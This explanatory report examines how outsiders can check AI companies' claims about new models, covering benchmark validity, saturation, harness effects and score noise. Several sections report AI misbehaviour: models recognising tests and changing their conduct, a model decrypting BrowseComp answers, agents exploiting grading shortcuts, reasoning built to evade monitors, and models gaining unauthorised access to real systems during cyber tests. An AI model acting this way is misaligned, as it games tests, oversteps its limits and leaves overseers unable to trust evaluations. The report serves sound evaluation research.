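# Checking AI vendors' claims: why verification trails new models and what outsiders can confirm

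## What does it take to check a claim about an AI model?

AI companies usually announce a new model with a web page of test scores, comparisons with rival models, examples of the model's work and assurances about its safety. Customers, journalists, investors and regulators act on these announcements, often within days. But most of the evidence comes from the company itself, and outsiders can confirm only some of it. How much they can confirm depends on the kind of claim and on what the company lets them see and run.

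When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, for example, its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" ("aligned" roughly means that it does what people intend). OpenAI said Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and helped prove a new theorem about prime numbers. In a test of whether a model stuck on a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target, OpenAI reported that Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that co-founder Greg Brockman ended the press briefing with the words in its title. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

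A reader who knew enough number theory could have confirmed the proof that day, but very little else, because only a limited set of organizations had access at first. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow over the coming days. Even with access, the 0% would be hard to check because it came from a test that OpenAI had built for itself, and it's hard to say what experiment would show that a model is the "most intelligent."

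### Models, checkpoints and harnesses

An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Training adjusts the weights, and developers save them many times along the way. Each saved version is a checkpoint, and several checkpoints may share a product name. This caused trouble long before Astra. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 piece by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, described how Anthropic had compared its new Claude 3 Opus with scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI had since released newer versions under the GPT-4 name, and one of them beat Opus on more than half of the tests for which Chan could find both scores. Chan didn't think Anthropic had acted unreasonably, because it had used the official numbers.

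A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A self-reported score is the result a company publishes after running a benchmark on its own model.

A language model takes in text or images and produces text, so to play a game it needs a program that shows it the board, carries out its moves, stores its notes and decides when to stop. This program, with its tools, prompts, retries and limits, is called the harness (or scaffold), and it can change the model's score a great deal. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes ARC-AGI-3, reports results for Astra with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% with a minimal harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, and 99.9% with one that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

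The fullest record of a launch is usually the system card, in which the developer reports a model's test results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than seventy pages long. Its topics include resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), false statements, and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. It also has sections on evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the company Apollo Research.

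### A score can hold up while the claim fails

Reproduction means running the same test on the same model in the same setup to see whether the result is the same. Replication means testing the same claim with different tasks, tools or models. A test is valid if it measures the ability that the claim is about, which can't be established by rerunning the test.

Researchers use these words differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reserves "reproducibility" for the same analysis of the same data, and notes that the word has historically had several meanings. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a split between getting statistically similar values again and reaching the same conclusion when the experimental setup varies. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is less reliable than it looks by the second standard, since a reader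 who saw only the 62.7% would get a rather different picture of the model.

As a number, though, the 99.9% is about as solid as these things get. The benchmark's own maker publishes it. With the more generous harness, ARC Prize tried six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, and every one of them scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. (Franzen's article has 98.6%, which is the score at the maximum setting. OpenAI's page gives the best score at any setting.)

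ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It calls the result a major milestone, but it said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. It also defines AGI differently from OpenAI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI did not base its talk of an AGI era on this score alone. A reader who does is inferring that Astra can do "most economically valuable work" from its performance on puzzle games.

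*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a way to check whether evidence supports a claim about an AI model. The first step is to identify what the claim is about. It may be a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or a construct, which is abstract and can't be measured directly, such as intelligence. The next step is to state the claim in full, for example "model A can be used as a calculator" or "model A is intelligent." Only then does the checker consider whether the evidence supports that particular claim. High marks on a standardized math test are decent evidence that a model can be used as a calculator, but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

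For this last step they list five types of validity, each of which amounts to a question about the test:

- Content validity: does it cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: do its results agree with a standard that people already have good reason to trust?
- Construct validity: does it measure the abstract quality itself, or something nearby, like skill at taking tests?
- External validity: do the results carry over to other settings?
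- Consequential validity: what happens in the world when people interpret and use the scores in this way?

Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with PhDs get only 65% right. They find that a very high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer such questions across specialized sciences in general needs more evidence, because GPQA covers only three subjects and uses one format. The claim that the model has general reasoning ability is largely unsupported.

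They describe these ratings as subjective, and perhaps no test could satisfy all five questions for a word like "reasoning." People also have good reasons to care about constructs. A business choosing a model wants to know whether the model is generally capable, not whether it knows organic chemistry. Chan's rule of thumb seems sensible. When one model scores much higher than another, it's reasonable to believe that it is better, but differences of less than 1% probably mean nothing.

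### The same model, the same test, the same setup and freedom to publish

To check a score fully, an outsider needs four things.

One requirement is access to the same model, meaning the checkpoint that the company scored. Buying a subscription may not provide this. OpenAI ran its evaluations in its research environment or through its developer interface, and warns that the output may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers of Anthropic's publicly available Claude Fable 5 had a worse problem because they couldn't readily tell whether the full model or a lesser one was answering under that name. Companies also replace their models. By November 2026, OpenAI had announced a successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

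The outsider also needs the same test, with its questions and scoring rule. Several rows in Astra's results table are labeled "internal," including design tasks, database migrations and most of the alignment tests, so nobody else can run them unless OpenAI shares them. The outsider also needs the same setup, meaning the same harness, amount of reasoning and time limits. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

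A tester needs to be free to publish its results. ARC Prize was free to publish both the 62.7% and the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI's launch page gives only the higher figure. A tester who needed the developer's permission to publish might have had to leave out the lower figure.

How many of the four an outsider gets depends largely on how the company releases the model.

| Kind of release | Same model? | Same test? | Same setup? | Freedom to publish? |
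|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights: anyone can download the model | Yes, if the developer scored the version it released | Yes, if the test is public | Yes, if the developer describes it fully | Yes |
| Public interface: anyone can send requests to the company's servers | Uncertain, since the company controls what answers | Yes, if the test is public and safeguards don't block it | Partly; some settings stay on the company's side | Mostly, within the terms of use |
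| Gated release: only users the developer approves | Approved users only, with the same uncertainty | Approved users only | Partly, sometimes with the developer's help | Depends on the agreement |
| Internal use only | No | No | No | Only about outputs that the company releases |

The same weights can belong in two rows. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is a gated release for organizations that apply and get approval, as Claude Mythos Preview was. An example for the bottom row is the general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, that Anthropic used internally to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

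A claim that fails on all four counts may still be true. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and says it ran the test without the commercial product's safeguards. The commercial version refuses to create even a proof-of-concept exploit, so a customer who reran ExploitBench would presumably get many refusals and learn almost nothing about whether the score is accurate. OpenAI has a decent reason for the restrictions, since attackers can use the same skill that defenders use to find flaws, and it plans to loosen them through Daybreak, its gated access program. Most people therefore have to take the score on trust, though the restrictions are no reason to doubt it.

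### Five kinds of claim

The four requirements apply best to benchmark scores, which are also the claims that most often hold up. Chan reviewed a string of misleading announcements and still judged that specific claims about benchmark performance are "almost always correct." The problem was the headlines, and Chan thought that even those were not necessarily exaggerated on purpose, because it is hard to know how well models perform. This is one researcher's view from 2024, but the ARC Prize figures for Astra are consistent with it.

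Claims that a model is the best, or that no other model can do something, are also claims about every rival. No finite number of tests can prove such a claim, though a single counterexample refutes it. OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date," but its own results table looks more like a tie. Astra comes first in three of the six coding rows, one of them an in-house test, and Anthropic's models lead the other three by at most 1.1 points. On a broader index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 65.7 to 61.2. OpenAI deserves some credit for printing the coding rows. However, it omitted two Claude models from three biology and chemistry tests because they refused most of the questions, which doesn't show that they couldn't answer them.

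A finding, such as a proof or a software flaw, can be checked without access to the model that produced it. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and a new proof from Astra lowers it to 186. Mathematicians can check the proof because OpenAI posted it.

How the finding came about is a separate claim. OpenAI says Astra "helped establish" the bound of 186. To check that, an outsider would want complete records showing who chose the problem, how many attempts failed, and what people contributed, but OpenAI shared only an abridged version of the model's reasoning. Anthropic also disclosed more about its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem than about how the proof was produced. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* links to the whole proof, written in a language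 that lets a computer check every step. It covers the eleven days of work behind the proof with only a timeline and excerpts that Anthropic selected.

Safety claims are probably the hardest to check, because they combine a measurement with a judgment. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a position paper addressed to a leading AI conference, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call the measurement descriptive (the model scores X on this test) and the judgment normative (the model is safe enough to release). They argue that the field's standards are backwards because the claims that matter most come with the least public evidence, a problem they call "evidential inversion." For example, if a company reports that an outside team found no dangerous increase in anyone's ability to make biological weapons, a reader needs the team's protocol,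 the scope of the test, and the threshold for "dangerous" with the reasons for it to evaluate the claim. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, companies almost never publish the protocol or those reasons. Their ranking of claims from "high" to "near zero" reproducibility is largely their own assessment, but Astra's launch fits the pattern, since outsiders could check the prime numbers but not the 0%.

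That 0% is a descriptive claim, and how much it means depends on the number of attempts. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. Whether the true rate is low enough for a customer to "delegate tasks with greater confidence," as OpenAI puts it, is a normative question, and the answer depends on what the customer is delegating. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. Outsiders can't easily rerun that test either, but a company has little reason to invent a result that makes its product look worse.

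## Why do evaluation tools trail the models they measure?

Even with the right model, questions and setup, an outsider learns little from a test that every leading model passes. Somebody has to build a harder test, and AI companies keep releasing models in the meantime. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models handle long tasks, builds such tests. Its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

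### Tests that stop separating models

A benchmark saturates when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens. They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They dropped those with unclear scoring or too few public results, then added others from the research literature, which left them with 60, all text-only. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and known faults, along with the scores of its top five models.

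For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error (roughly, how far the gap might move by chance with a different set of questions). Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division. The index equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

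The "nearly half" figure depends on how the index counts questions. Suppose the best model gets 90% and the fifth gets 88% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the gap is real and the index is practically zero. But Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. The 10,000 questions then count as 100, the standard error becomes 4.4 points, and the index rises to 0.82. When they used the raw number of questions instead, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories.

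Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, meaning they no longer separated the leading models. The share was higher among benchmarks more than five years old, at 54.5%, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Larger tests take longer to saturate, but this is partly a result of the formula, since more questions reduce noise and so lower the index for the same gap. Benchmarks with secret questions did no better than public ones, but there were only four of them, too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help. Tests written by experts seem less saturated than other tests of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues list one of these, ARC-AGI, as unsaturated, but Astra has since scored 99.9% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3.

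Saturation can be good news, because near-perfect scores on a valid test mean that models can now do the task. But scores can also level off because of faults in the test, as OpenAI found before it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

### What a harder test costs

GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000 to make, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says the price shocked many academics in 2024. Tests of long tasks cost far more, mainly because people have to be paid to do the tasks first. METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon," the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. The same essay estimates the cost at more than a million dollars, not counting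 task design. That is a little over $300 an hour, a high but plausible rate for specialists.

METR has needed longer tasks for a while. Most of the tasks used to estimate its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the strongest models were exceeding the range the tasks could measure. The November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

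METR also asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, test-building still moves at roughly the speed of human experts, while much of the work on models is getting faster.

Running the tests is also expensive. A tester who wants 100 attempts at a task that takes an agent a day must pay for 100 days of agent time, even if all the attempts run at once. Small groups save money by testing less, which is why some of the evidence on test-aware models later in this section comes from a single prompt.

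Results from a new test also have to be made comparable with results from the old one. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models' results on two versions of METR's time horizon test. If one model had twice the horizon of another on the old version, it tended to have about 2.3 times the horizon on the new one (plausible range 2.0 to 2.6). Fitting a single trend line to old and new results might therefore make part of the change in the test look like an acceleration in AI.

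### Nine months of building

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can handle. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months.

Suppose a team needs nine months to build a test. In that time, the length of tasks models can manage grows by a factor of 2^(9/8), or about 2.2, at the slower rate and 2^(9/4.7), or about 3.8, at the faster one. If the team started in November and planned for tasks 2.2 times as long as models could then manage, it would expect to finish just in time. At the faster rate, models would catch up with the test after a little more than five months, nearly four months before it was finished.

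A test should also stay useful for a while after it is ready. To stay ahead of models for a year after those nine months, its tasks would have to be about 6 times as long as today's at the slower rate, and 22 times as long at the faster one. If models can handle one-hour tasks today, the team would need, at the faster rate, tasks that take a person almost three working days, along with people willing to do them.

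The calculation assumes that growth stays exponential at a steady rate, and that human working time is a fair measure of difficulty for an AI. The nine months are only an illustration. The doubling times are estimates from a limited number of models, and a figure that dropped from 8 to 4.7 in three months is probably not precise to one decimal place.

Later models give no sign of a slowdown. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network, in April 2026. AISI then built harder ranges with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, both of those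 models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. (AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so ordinary users wouldn't get the same results.)

AISI started on its harder ranges after April, and a model that OpenAI launched on September 3 has already solved the hardest of them. This can't show whether the doubling time is still 4.7 months, because solving a range doesn't translate directly into a doubling time.

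### Little time and few testers

Testers also get less time with each model than they would like. In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run safety evaluations that had taken months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

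That answer is fair for existing tests, since a computer can rerun a thousand questions overnight. It is less convincing for finding problems that nobody has written a test for, which was the tester's point. A company has reasons to hurry. Each month of testing costs it sales and gives competitors time to catch up, and a model that is good at finding software flaws could help defenders as soon as they get it. But long agent tasks have made thorough testing slower over the same period.

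Judging by who publishes the results, only a few organizations can do this work. Costa assembled a record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found 71 substantive measurements of capability, cost or effects in the field, 52 of them from one METR program. None of the 35 open-weight systems in the record had a METR time horizon.

Costa chose the systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's data, and calls the record an audit sample, so METR's share of all testing is surely smaller than its share of this record. The record also doesn't count qualified people. Still, the 52 results come from one set of tasks, so they don't amount to 52 independent checks. If METR's tasks share a flaw, few other groups have long-running measurements that would expose it.

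### Models that recognize a test

A test is supposed to show how a model will behave when people use it, which is harder if the model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. OpenAI has found that reasoning showing evaluation awareness increased in its o3 model and newer ones during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), even though the training was aimed at capabilities. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

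Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behavior, examined a related problem in August 2026 by varying the user information given to a model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a logged-in user's email address in the model's input. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this feature to present Claude with 280 users in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Each user's file also gave a name and a job. Claude did four kinds of task in which the user's identity shouldn't matter, such as grading an answer or estimating its own chance of solving a hard problem.

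The average differences were tiny. With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident about hard problems. It graded 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the effect was much larger for some people, especially safety researchers, who were 23 of the 280 users but eight of the ten with the largest total effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own behavior, nearly eight standard deviations outside the usual variation between ordinary users. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

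Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on 24 models from six families. In 22 of them, reported confidence was lower with Askell as the user than with ordinary users, and the difference was significant in 16 of those.

A company that reads the model's written reasoning may still miss this. Of 14,066 pieces of reasoning in the main experiment, 0.84% mentioned who the user was and 1.5% mentioned a test. (For both Claude models in that experiment, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning.) When the user was Askell, the older models Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 30% and 64% of cases, respectively. The latest GPT and Claude models do so in less than 3% of cases, although their behavior still shifts. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception, at 63%.

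Zhong and colleagues document that newer models reveal less but don't establish why. One result helps explain why reading the reasoning fails. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *面对对齐研究者，Claude会心虚* that 80 to 83% of the drop in confidence remained when the researchers switched off the models' reasoning. When they instead described the user's job outright, as testing Claude for misbehavior, only 45% of the effect remained. The reaction to a famous name thus seems mostly not to depend on written reasoning, so "hiding" may be the wrong word for it.

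The study doesn't show that Claude cheats on safety tests, and it didn't vary whether Claude was being tested. But many alignment tests use invented people and companies, so they would miss any behavior that depends on a real person. Testing from a personal account has the opposite problem, because Claude may treat a safety researcher a little differently from an ordinary customer.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them it was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and tested one sentence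 in one environment. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, found a similar pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a test and in 39% when it didn't. This is weaker evidence that recognizing the test caused the difference, because an obvious hazard might both give the test away and make the model careful.

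On the other side, *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* compared answers to the same prompts with and without a mention of testing in the reasoning, and found small or negligible differences across eight open-weight models and four benchmarks. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, the reverse of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

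This may explain some of the disagreement. The line in peralice's experiment announced a benchmark and also hinted that it was about behavior. If this explanation is right, testers should worry less about whether a model infers that it is being tested and more about whether it can infer what they are looking for.

Companies could help by publishing more about how awareness of being tested affects their models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2 with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, but cheema seems right that readers also need to know which way the choices changed, and by how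 much. Without that, the 43% figure casts doubt on the other alignment results, and readers can't correct them.

### How did the agent earn the score?

A model that recognizes a test may look up the answers. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. In some cases, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

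A model taking a multiple-choice test can only give answers, but an agent can read files, search the web, run programs and sometimes alter the files that decide its grade. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore treat an agent benchmark as four things: an environment, the information the agent can reach, a scoring rule, and a way to verify that the agent earned its score by using the ability being tested. Many benchmarks have the first three but do little to verify how the agent earned its score.

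Their audit checks whether the setup exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. All three must happen, so an agent that reads a hidden answer file and then ignores it hasn't inflated its score. Where possible, they measure the effect by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. An agent that gets 1.0 with a leaked answer and 0.3 without it has a gap of 0.7.

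In one task, an agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given size in order. The task mentioned a publicly documented best solution with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted the published design and received full marks, with no sign in the log that it had searched for a solution itself. It's hard to call this cheating, since a sensible engineer would also look up the design, but the score isn't evidence that the agent can discover good algorithms.

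Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. They found agents exploiting exposed shortcuts in 67.0% of the logs from one benchmark, Frontier Science, and in 66.7% of the tasks in another, AutoLab. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the gap was between 0.45 and 1.00. These are the audit's most striking results, not an average for agent benchmarks. The audit relies on a language model to judge each suspicious event and checks the model's citations against the log. It also needs complete logs, which companies seldom release with their scores.

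Test environments can fail more seriously. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. It found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests.

### Detectors, research and code

Testing a model before release is one job. Checking what it produces afterwards is another, and those tools often trail as well.

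Software for detecting AI-written text has a poor record. In January 2023, OpenAI released a free detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. It withdrew the detector six months later because of its low accuracy. If a teacher had run it on 1,000 essays of which 100 were AI-written, it would have flagged about 26 of those and 81 of the 900 written by people. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Commercial vendors have sometimes exaggerated their detectors' accuracy. Workado advertised 98%, but its detector was 53% accurate in testing. These figures are for older detectors and models, and newer products may well be better. But a detector of this kind has to learn from examples of AI writing, so it trails each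 new model at first.

AI-generated images are easier to identify, at least for the company whose model made them. In May 2024 OpenAI said that its image detector recognized about 98% of pictures from its own DALL-E 3 but only 5 to 10% of those from other companies' models. It gave access to selected research laboratories and journalism nonprofits. Google adds an invisible watermark to its AI images, and in May 2025 it opened a detector for the watermark to early testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. That November it let anyone check an image in its Gemini app. Restricting access makes it harder for a forger to keep altering a picture until it passes, but the people most likely to need a detector may not have one. Finding no Google watermark also shows very little about whether another company's model made a picture.

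AI systems that carry out research raise a similar problem, because outsiders can often inspect a system's code but still have no way to check its reported findings. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83%, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a particular run. Only 38% had any reported method for checking that their results were new.

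Tests automate part of the checking of AI-written software, but they miss a good deal. In August 2025, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing work METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. That model is now very old, and newer ones surely do better. But human reviewers haven't sped up nearly as much, and an agent can produce more code in an afternoon than a person can read carefully in a week.

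### Where checking keeps up

Formal verification is the best counterexample. Someone proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, rather than testing it on many inputs, and a proof checker confirms each step. This used to be slow. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after having to patch bugs.

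Here the same progress that makes AI-written code hard to keep up with also makes it easier to check. Nobody has to trust Claude's judgment about whether a proof is correct, but people do have to read carefully what it proves. For one library, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It doesn't show that the library does what its users want or that it is safe with larger inputs.

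Evaluators have had successes too. AISI has run comparable cyber tests since 2023, so it can estimate a doubling time. Zero Energy was hard enough to separate Astra clearly from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't show which of the two Astra models is better because both solved it every time. Even by the fairly strict standard of Akhtar and colleagues, 31 of their 60 benchmarks were not highly saturated.

Another possible reason is that abilities that are easy to check are easy to train, since reinforcement learning works best when a computer can tell right answers from wrong ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that it may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. METR's newer tasks fit that pattern. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at grading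 philosophical arguments. So models may be improving more slowly where tests are weakest, which would be reassuring, but there is no good way to measure whether they are.

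## How much can a published score change while the model stays the same?

A model's score depends on how the test is run, even if the test is hard and up to date. The tester chooses which tasks to include, how many times to repeat them, which tools to provide, how long the model may reason and what counts as a success. Companies make these choices differently and often change them between releases.

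SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and it soon became a standard coding test for new models. It has 500 tasks, mostly bug fixes, from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The changed code must then pass a set of automated tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail until the bug is fixed, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

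| Model | Tasks | How the company ran and scored them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | With command-line, file-editing and planning tools |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | 500 | Without the planning tool; reasoning off |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Average of 5 runs; reasoning off |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Average of 25 runs; maximum reasoning effort |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 500 | Average of 5 runs; maximum reasoning effort |
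| OpenAI's models from o3-mini on | 477 | Average of 4 runs, where OpenAI gave a number |
| Google's Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Average of 10 runs, with command-line, file and submission tools |
| OpenAI's models after February 2026 | None | OpenAI stopped reporting the score, citing faulty tests and contamination |

Several of the differences in the table hardly matter. For example, OpenAI left out 23 tasks that it had trouble running. Suppose a model solves 80% of the other 477. Its score on the full set would be 76.3% if it failed all 23 and 80.9% if it solved them all. The real effect is probably much smaller than either extreme. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch leaves out 16 tasks for similar reasons, and that dropping them from one set of published results for GPT-5 Mini would change its score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

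Anthropic's changes also seem to have only a small effect where anyone can check it. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 with reasoning off and 80.6% with it on. For Opus 4.6, it reported 80.8%, or 81.4% with a prompt that told the model to be thorough and to use its tools more than 100 times if it could. Although their setups differ, the two models probably did about equally well.

### Luck

Part of any gap between two scores is due to chance. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 76.5% to 83.5%.

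Rerunning the same 500 tasks also changes the score, though less than switching to 500 new ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models in two harnesses at two settings each. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then tried a different solution.

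One of the models, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The formula above would give 2.2. The real figure is lower because the model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, so only the remaining tasks vary much between runs. At that spread, averaging 5 runs reduces the run-to-run error to about 0.5 points, and averaging 25 reduces it to about 0.2. Averaging more runs makes a score steadier without raising or lowering it on average. Anthropic's switch from 5 runs to 25 and back is therefore one of the least worrying entries in the table, although more runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 500 tasks.

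Smaller tests are noisier. GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science benchmark, has a standard error of about 3 points for a model that scores 77%. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on it with different prompts and sampling settings and got averages from 74% to 80%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* attributes this range to the configuration. Epoch itself reports that the differences weren't statistically significant and that scores vary about as much when the configuration stays the same, so the six-point range is good evidence of noise in the test but not of an effect from the prompt.

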